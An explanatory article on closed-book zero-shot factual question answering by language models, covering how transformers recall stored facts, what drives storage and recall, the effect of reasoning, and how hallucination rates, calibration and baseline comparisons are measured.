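# Closed-book zero-shot question answering by language models, and the calibration of their confident answers

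## The task: answering from memory, without examples or documents

In closed-book zero-shot question answering, a language model answers factual questions from memory. "Closed-book" means that the model has no documents or search engine to consult, and "zero-shot" means that the prompt (the text that goes into the model) contains no solved examples to imitate. The model has to rely on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted. Researchers use this setting to find out which facts a model can produce unaided. It also shows that a model often answers just as fluently when it lacks the fact.

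### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text: usually whole words where the word is common, fragments where it is rare. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a run of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, set out for GPT-2:

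p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of the text x, and the bar means "given". To produce an answer, a program uses the probabilities to pick a token (this step is called decoding), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the answer ends, without checking the text against facts about the world.

A small case makes the probabilities concrete. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, printed the top candidates of BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. Converted from logarithms, they come to about 17% each for Rome and Florence, 15% for Naples, 9% for Milan and 8% for Bologna. The right answer is Florence; Rome stood first in the list. All five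 candidates are Italian cities, so the model had the kind of answer right and very little grip on which one. (Petroni and colleagues found this generally: even the wrong predictions were mostly of the right type.)

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its successor, GPT-3, processed 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and English Wikipedia, repeating the Wikipedia part about 3.4 times. Nobody enters facts into the model. A sentence giving Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth date is more text to predict, but a model can predict the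 date well only if its weights somehow carry it. Facts that a model can produce because training left them in its weights are called its parametric knowledge.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as if the first had come from a quiz sheet.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, the version that nearly everyone uses in a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual method as further training on example responses, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of reply that people prefer. Post-trained models also normally use a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.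 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made models somewhat more accurate but much worse at matching confidence to accuracy.

### Two conditions, four combinations

"Closed-book" and "zero-shot" are separate conditions. In closed-book question answering, a model answers from its weights alone, with no documents, search or tools. In the open-book version, it also has relevant text that someone has supplied or a system has retrieved. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, without changing the model's weights.

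Either condition can hold without the other. The question below comes from SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The answer is Michio Sugeno. The surrounding examples and the supplied sentence are invented for illustration.

| Setting | What the prompt holds |
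|---|---|
| Closed-book, zero-shot | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? |
| Closed-book, few-shot | What is the capital of Australia? Canberra. Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*? Charles Darwin. Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? |
| Open-book, zero-shot | The 2010 Rosenblatt Award of the IEEE went to Michio Sugeno. Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? |
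| Open-book, few-shot | Two short passages, each with a question and its answer; then the sentence about Sugeno and the question about the award |

The solved examples in the second row show the form of the answer, a bare name with no preamble, but contain nothing about the award. A zero-shot prompt lacks this help. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) concede that zero-shot is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may need an example to see what format the asker wants. The supplied sentence in the third row contains the answer, so the model no longer has to recall anything.

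An instruction does not spoil the zero-shot condition, and instructions can be quite long. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), one prompt tells the model to answer from its own knowledge, to name a single entity as concisely as possible, to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and to reason step by step first. It even lists sample answers, such as "New York", to show how the final answer should look. None of them comes attached to a question, so the model sees no solved example and the prompt is still zero-shot. (A companion prompt leaves out the permission to say "I don't know". Small differences like that one turn out to matter.)

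A task can still be zero-shot and closed-book if the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed the question and reasoning back in with a second prompt that asked for the final answer. They called the method zero-shot because it uses no worked examples. It is also closed-book because the model wrote the reasoning itself, without outside information.

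Writing out steps can still change a model's answers a great deal. It raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which involves less calculation. Most factual questions are more like those in CommonsenseQA, though some require a calculation. To give the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, a model can recall two birth dates and subtract. Many newer models write out their reasoning before every answer without being prompted to, and a test on them still counts as zero-shot.

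### What the task is not

Multiple-choice tests are a convenient version of this task for some purposes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, a four-option test across 57 disciplines, because a researcher can read the probability of each option directly from the model's output. In the GPT-3 experiments, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the options on such tests, so the model did not have to write an answer.

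Multiple-choice options give information away by letting a model eliminate wrong answers, which it can't do with an open question. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of when models choose to search, includes multiple-choice questions meant to lie outside the models' stored knowledge, so that a model without search ought to abstain. The models that answered anyway were right 69–79% of the time. One question was which precious metal's price had fallen by a certain number of rupees per 10 grams, and anyone who knows roughly what gold and silver cost can make a decent guess without having seen the news.

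Reading comprehension tasks give the model a passage that contains the answer, so a model that reads well can score well without any stored knowledge of the subject. Traditional open-domain question answering is harder because the system must find the relevant passage in a large collection such as Wikipedia. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares this to an open-book exam, and the closed-book task to an exam for which the student had to memorize everything beforehand.

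The same goes for a chatbot that searches the web before replying. Its accuracy depends on the search engine and on how well it reads the results, so a high score can reveal almost nothing about what the model recalls. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report near-perfect performance on *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, when models could use tools, while the best model without tools answered just over half correctly.

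Correct answers on tests of web search don't always come from retrieval. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all search tools from models taking such tests, and they still answered a substantial share of the questions correctly. On one test, BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without search and 49.4 points higher with it. A correct answer without tools doesn't prove that the model memorized that particular fact, since it could have inferred or guessed the answer.

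### Correct, wrong or abstained

A response to a closed-book question can be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues define these outcomes for SimpleQA and illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men, even if it adds that the model is not totally sure about van Dijk. "I don't know" and advice to look it up both count as not attempted, which is also called abstention.

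Haas and colleagues instructed their grader, a language model, to mark a reply as not attempted if it lists several candidates without settling on one, so that a model can't improve its score by listing many guesses. A hedged reply that does commit to one answer is graded on that answer. Some replies are still hard to classify. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is seven, and a model replied that the show never gives a precise number. That reply is arguably a false claim about the show, but it also avoids answering the question, and repeated runs of the original grader produced different grades for such replies.

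A wrong answer of this sort is called a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. A model's hallucination rate depends on the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test that penalizes wrong guesses but not abstentions, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 15, its hallucination rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Measured against all 100 questions, the rate would be 45%.

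Confidence is a number or phrase taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct.

### Where the task came from

GPT-2 gave one of the first measured results, in 2019. Radford and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, a collection of real queries that people had typed into a search engine, and it answered 4.1% of them correctly. The smallest version of the model did no better than a baseline that returned the most common answer for each type of question, which scored 1.0%. (Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and claimed 17.)

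GPT-2's 30 most confident answers include clear errors. Its most confident answer, at 83%, correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of the book on the origin of species. But it also named California as the largest US state by land mass, with 59% confidence, and Montana as the state on Montana's western border, with 52%.

OpenAI called these tests zero-shot, meaning the model had no training on data made for the task. But the Natural Questions prompt began with example questions and answers, which makes that test few-shot in today's terms. A year later, Brown and colleagues pointed out the ambiguity and reserved "zero-shot" for prompts without demonstrations.

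Petroni and colleagues tested stored facts more directly, also in 2019. For their probe, LAMA, they turned facts such as Dante's birthplace into sentences with a gap, and credited a model with knowing a fact if it could fill the gap without further training. They allowed only answers one token long, because generating longer ones involves extra settings that would obscure what they wanted to measure. Across 41 kinds of relation from the database Wikidata, BERT-large's first choice was right 32.3% of the time. Always naming the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, so a good part of that success required no knowledge of the particular subject. On one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, the model reached 74.5%. Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT might simply have learned which names tend to occur together.

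In 2020, Roberts and colleagues moved from filling gaps in sentences to answering real questions, and named the task "closed-book question answering". They took T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters (weights), and trained it further on each dataset's questions and answers, without the accompanying documents. The largest versions performed competitively with systems that looked things up. This was closed-book but not zero-shot, because the models had been trained on question-and-answer pairs. Roberts and colleagues also reported that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

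The GPT-3 experiments later that year combined the two conditions. Brown and colleagues used the same three datasets as Roberts and colleagues, allowed no further training, and in one setting gave no examples. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, the zero-shot score was 64.3%, already above T5's best. On Natural Questions it was 14.6%, and it roughly doubled to 29.9% when the prompt included solved examples. The examples could hardly have taught the model that many facts. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. If so, a zero-shot score partly reflects whether the model worked out what sort of answer the test required.

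Both lines of work continue. *REAP* (2026), a system for extracting structured facts from a model's weights, descends from LAMA through a series of challenges that began in 2022. In these challenges, a relation may have no correct object, one, or several. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure facts that may have more than one verified account. The model receives only the question, and its reply counts as complete only if it contains every verified answer and no wrong one.

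## What a zero-shot answer relies on: stored facts and the wording of the prompt

Given the words "The capital of Peru is", a language model will almost certainly continue with "Lima". The name isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights. Researchers partly understand how it gets from the weights to the output, mostly through experiments in which they disrupt a model's internal computation and see how this affects the answer.

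### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each layer adds two updates to each vector:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector of token i after layer l. The update a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The update m comes from a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. So what the weights store about Peru can affect the answer only if it reaches the position of the word "is" by the last layer.

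Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where this information first appears. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that vector carried something the answer depends on.

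Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward update at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention update. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward sublayers in the middle of the network work like a lookup table that takes in a pattern representing the subject and returns properties of the subject.

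They then tested the idea by editing the model's weights. A small change to one weight matrix could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, and across 10,000 such edits the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer, because later work by other researchers showed that one can also change a fact by editing layers where tracing does not locate it.

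In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They blocked attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers and found that this process has three steps.

1. **The subject's vector fills up with associations.** Geva and colleagues translated the vector at the end of "Iron Man" into vocabulary, and the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of a subject's top 50 tokens were words that Wikipedia uses in passages about it. Switching off early feed-forward sublayers cut this share by about 88%; switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
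2. **The relation reaches the last token.** In the Peru example, the relation is "the capital of". Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.
3. **The last token extracts the attribute.** In the upper layers, attention at the last token draws on the subject's vector, and blocking that link lowered the probability by up to 60%. The right attribute ranked around 1,000th, on average, among the tokens that the subject's vector favored, and extraction moved it to first place.

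The vector at "Peru" comes to encode many things associated with Peru, including Lima, and the word "capital" determines which one the model extracts. Attention moves this information between positions, but its weights also store some of the facts. In roughly a third of the extractions, the weights of a single attention component already linked the subject to the attribute.

Geva and colleagues analyzed only queries that the models got right, so their three steps describe successful recall. Newer models seem to differ in where the first step happens. Choe, Cho and colleagues traced facts through 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). GPT and Llama models relied on early feed-forward sublayers, as expected, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues' method of disabling a component had hardly any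 effect on these Qwen attention layers, and only a blunter method, setting their output to zero, confirmed the result. Google's Gemma 2 looks more like GPT. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on its 2-billion-parameter version and found that feed-forward sublayers were most important, relative to attention, in layers 3 to 10.

### What decides whether a fact is stored

Larger models store more facts. Roberts and colleagues tested T5 at four sizes, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, and its score on TriviaQA's quiz questions rose with each increase in size: 29.1%, 35.9%, 43.4% and 50.1%. The training task also matters. The largest T5 reached 60.5%, with no added parameters, after extra pretraining on filling in names and dates blanked out of Wikipedia sentences.

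Unlike a zero-shot model, these T5 models had trained on question-and-answer pairs, which can inflate a score. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) trained BART, a model of the same era, similarly on WebQuestions, a set of questions from web searches. Of BART's 609 correct answers, 604 also occurred as answers in the training set.

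How often a fact occurs in the training text matters at least as much as size. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted, for each question, the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. (The prompts contained four solved examples, so this was few-shot. Other numbers of examples gave similar trends.)

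People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, so these questions do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether relevant training documents cause higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly at all on those that had few, which the first model had also answered poorly.

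One estimate, based on the trend across BLOOM's sizes, was that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too high. Recent models, presumably far smaller, store most of the rare facts that researchers have tested, though they often fail to produce them.

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot count the documents that mention a fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a 2022 paper, introduced a widely used substitute. Its test set, PopQA, consists of questions generated from facts in Wikidata, and the paper uses the popularity of the entity in each question to estimate how often the web discusses that entity. This measure is rough, and probably roughest for the rarest facts, since even a famous person can have an obscure thesis adviser. Kandpal and colleagues found that when subject and answer occurred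 together in fewer than five documents, counts of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy.

When a model's training data is public, researchers can check whether it contains the answer to a question. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did this with nanochat, a family of small models trained on an open collection of 97 million web documents. For each of 3,610 Natural Questions items, they retrieved the 100 most promising documents, searched them for the answer, and used another language model to discard coincidental matches. For example, one question asks whom Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about, and the listed answer, Rihanna, appeared in a text about Icelandic musicians. About two thirds of the questions had an answer in the collection.

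The 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat answered 19.6% of those questions correctly, and 0.8% of the rest. The 0.8% is one of the cleanest available tests of guessing, and it suggests that guessing contributes very little on questions like these. The test is imperfect because the unanswerable group also contains questions that would trip up any model, such as who won "last year's" women's basketball title. The model still failed on about four out of five questions whose answers it had processed in training, so one occurrence in the training text is far from enough. Accuracy was more than twice as high for facts found in more than 50 documents as for facts found in 1–5.

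The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, scored below 1% no matter how common the fact was. They could barely answer questions at all, scoring only 2–3% even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of what they had stored, and may not be due to a lack of capacity to memorize, as Gu and colleagues suggest. T5's smallest version, with less than half as many parameters, got 25.9% on Natural Questions after training on the question format.

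For *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organizations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, numbered afresh in each document, so that a model could learn how sentences about people work without learning anything about a particular person. For each model trained this way, they trained a matching model on the original text. On two closed-book tests, the models trained on the original text scored between 11% and 40%, and those trained on the anonymized text scored between 0.4% and 3.9%.

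Part of that collapse is built into the test, because the questions were anonymized too, and a question about where PERSON1 was born can't be answered. But the anonymized models hadn't lost their general ability. When the prompt included a relevant passage, they did slightly better on Natural Questions than their non-anonymized counterparts, 28.0% against 23.8% in one matched pair. Models evidently don't need stored facts about named things to answer in fluent English or read a passage correctly, but they do need them to answer closed-book questions.

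### Facts stored but not recalled

A model may have stored a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In an early example from 2021, Wang and colleagues trained BART further on about 500 Wikipedia passages until it could restore roughly two thirds of the blanked-out facts in them. They then trained it to answer questions, but it still got most questions about those passages wrong.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a precise form. They take a question, collect correct and incorrect candidate answers, and let some scoring method rank them. The model's knowledge of the fact, under that method, is

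K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

Two correct phrasings and five wrong answers make ten pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in eight of them, K is 0.8. An external scoring method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal one uses the vectors inside the model. If an internal method yields a higher K than every external one, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

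The study tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal method was a simple classifier, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's vectors. It measured 40% more knowledge than the best external method on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The study drew 1,000 answers from the model for each question. For 9% of the questions, the true answer never appeared among them, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong candidate.

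Still, the classifier only had to recognize an answer that the researchers had supplied, which is easier than producing it. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may recognize it in a list.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. Their method, described in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, doesn't require looking inside the model, so they could test commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two went in one direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two in the other, such as "Which band played its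 first gig at the Boardwalk club?" They counted a fact as stored if the model was right most of the time on either storage test, and as known only if it was right most of the time on all four questions.

Larger models stored more of the facts but still failed to recall many of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the share that were stored but could not be recalled grew. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they did not reason first.

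The gap between storage and recall is partly due to how they are defined. A fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after four, and a 100-word run-up may let a model infer an answer it never stored, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed. Comparisons that apply the same test to both sides are safer, such as the one between popular and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. If this holds beyond Wikipedia, the frequency effect that Kandpal and colleagues found has changed in the strongest models, where rarity now interferes mainly with recall.

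The second is the direction of the question. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A, a pattern known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice versions, however, the reverse questions were no harder, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. The models could pick the right answer from a list but had trouble producing it, which counts against the usual explanation that a model learns the link in only one direction.

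### What the prompt has to convey

When a base model is given only a question, the prompt doesn't specify whether to answer it, what form the answer should take, or how precise it should be. A good answer can be marked wrong only because its precision differs from that of the listed answer. For the Natural Questions item on where the US launches space shuttles from, the listed answer is "florida". T5 answered "kennedy lc39b", the launch complex, and received no credit.

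Solved examples settle all three, and the GPT-3 results of 2020 show what they were worth. These are the percentages that Brown and colleagues reported on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Zero-shot | One example | Few-shot | Gain, zero- to few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 27.1 |

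A single example produced more than half of the gain on the first two sets and 40% of it on the third. The example presumably showed the model what form the answer should take, since the stored facts stayed the same. Form mattered because an answer counted as correct only if it matched a listed one almost word for word.

An unfamiliar style, which Brown and colleagues suspected was the problem, would explain the unequal gains. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz leagues and are complete sentences with one short answer, a form common on the web. The other two sets consist of search queries, and WebQuestions also takes its answers from Freebase, a database whose conventions a model cannot guess. If style was the problem, the zero-shot score understated what GPT-3 had stored by a wide margin on WebQuestions but only slightly on TriviaQA.

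Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example responses, removed much of this handicap by training the model to treat a question as something to answer. The post-trained models in Calderon and colleagues' storage test had been trained so strongly to answer questions that they did not reliably finish a sentence from Wikipedia, so the test also had a version in question form. The asker can now also describe the format instead of demonstrating it. When Calderon and colleagues told the models to give concise answers and nothing else, without providing examples, fewer than 5% of the responses were too vague, incomplete or evasive to grade as right or wrong.

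It's less clear that this training adds facts, and some evidence suggests it mostly doesn't. When Roberts and colleagues trained T5 on questions and answers, its accuracy on held-out questions usually leveled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 steps, about what one would expect if it was learning how to answer questions rather than learning new facts. Such training can even do damage, as when BART restored fewer of the facts it had memorized after it learned to answer questions.

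### How much the wording matters

Rephrasing a question makes little difference, on average, to how well a post-trained model answers it. Calderon and colleagues wrote each question in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more natural. They ran 104 statistical comparisons, covering all 13 models with and without reasoning, and found no significant effect of phrasing. Individual answers may still change with the wording, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Both versions were also clear, specific questions that had passed strict filtering, whereas the questions people type into a chatbot are often less clear.

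Reversing a question can change how well a model answers it, as GPT-5's nine-point drop shows, and so can changing the instructions around it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models that already reason before they answer, and found that telling them to think step by step still improved their results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The same models don't need that instruction for mathematics or programming, where their training had rewarded good reasoning. Apparently they had not learned to reason in the way that best retrieves a fact.

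### Whether reasoning helps with a single fact

Models trained to reason can recall more facts when they reason before answering, even facts that can't be worked out, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame. In 2022, by contrast, the instruction to think step by step lowered scores on commonsense questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, so that the stored facts stayed the same. Reasoning raised accuracy for every model on both question sets. It also let the models reach answers that they otherwise almost never gave. With up to 100 attempts per question, the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once nearly doubled. Questions labeled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain doesn't seem to come from breaking a problem into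 parts.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the benefit came from the length. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, results on that test got worse.

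The rest of the benefit comes from the content of the reasoning. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the listed facts into the prompt without the answer, and the model was right again. With meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming and credit it with most of the benefit of reasoning. That may hold over many attempts at a question, but on a single attempt most of the benefit seems to come from filler, since the model's accuracy was 27.9% with its real reasoning and 26.2% with meaningless text.

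Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it added 20.1 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts and 11.3 to its recall of popular ones, and it shrank GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, and 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

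The recalled facts can be false, which makes a right answer less likely. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the texts with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared texts about the same question. Keeping only the texts whose facts had all passed the check would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. The check needs a search engine, so it isn't available in a closed-book setting, but training is. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers to factual questions teaches models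 to recall more of what they have stored.

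## The setting as a baseline, and how its scores are read

A closed-book zero-shot answer needs only a model and a question, which makes it a natural baseline: the score with which researchers compare anything they add. They might add retrieved documents, a search tool, solved examples, or a debate in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Whatever they add, they can credit it only with the difference:

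gain = score with the addition − score of the bare answer

On BrowseComp, for instance, search accounts for only 49.4 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 69.8 points. The gain is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers the documents spoiled. If they correct ten answers and spoil four that the model would have got right from memory, the gain is six.

When a model scores high on a task without the documents that come with it, it did not need them for most of the questions. Similarly, models could often answer the multiple-choice questions by elimination, without search. They got 69–79% right that way, so a search system that scored 80% would have demonstrated very little.

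### A subtraction worked through

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with and without web search. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model writes the follow-up questions, so that every conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then picks out individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. For coding, the judge grades whole responses, checking for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist.

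The hallucination rate here is therefore the share of checked claims (or coding responses) that fail, which differs from the definition that AA-Omniscience uses. These are the percentages for Claude Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, both from late 2025:

| Domain | Opus 4.5, no search | With search | Change | GPT-5.2, no search | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
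| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | −11.8 | 33.5 | 35.6 | +2.1 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | −54.4 | 75.3 | 52.6 | −22.7 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | −56.4 | 74.0 | 48.8 | −25.2 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | +3.3 | 32.2 | 15.8 | −16.4 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | −29.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 | −15.6 |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Nearly all of that reduction came from research papers and medical guidelines. With search, Opus did slightly worse in coding, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but neither suggests that search helped.

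The measured benefit of search depends on the baseline. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46.4% with neither reasoning nor search, and 35.6% with both. Comparing only these two figures might lead someone to credit search with the 10.8-point improvement. But reasoning alone lowered the rate to 33.5%, and adding search did not lower it further. Averaged over the four domains, the same mistake would credit search with an improvement of 20.6 points instead of 15.6.

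Some of the 29.8-point improvement must come from better citing, though we can't tell from the scores how much. A true claim with a bad citation counts as hallucinated, and a model without search has to recall the source as well as the fact. On research papers, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. The closed-book rates of 84% and 86% therefore don't mean that five out of six claims were false.

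### Confounds

**Memorized test questions.** If the training text contained the test's questions and answers, the bare score rises and any addition looks less useful than it is. Test makers can guard against this by keeping questions private. Artificial Analysis, which makes AA-Omniscience, published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions. It dropped those 600 from version 1.1, which appeared in October 2026 with a new public set. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Since the public questions were new, this mainly shows that the two sets are about equally hard. If a gap appears later, memorization will be the likely explanation.

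**Prompt format.** Adding solved examples to the prompt can raise a score a great deal without supplying any of the facts, as it did for GPT-3. A researcher who added both examples and documents, then compared the result with the zero-shot score, would wrongly attribute the gain from the examples to the documents. Permission to abstain also affects the score. The AA-Omniscience prompt instructs the model to give only the answer, and to make it clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Without that instruction, the model would presumably guess more often, and some of those guesses would be right.

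**Unequal compute.** Extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they carry no information, as the filler text did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Retrieved passages and debates also add tokens, often thousands, and a debate gives the model several attempts. The fair baseline for a debate among five copies is a majority vote among five independent answers. If the vote scores as well as the debate, reading each other's answers did not improve the copies' score.

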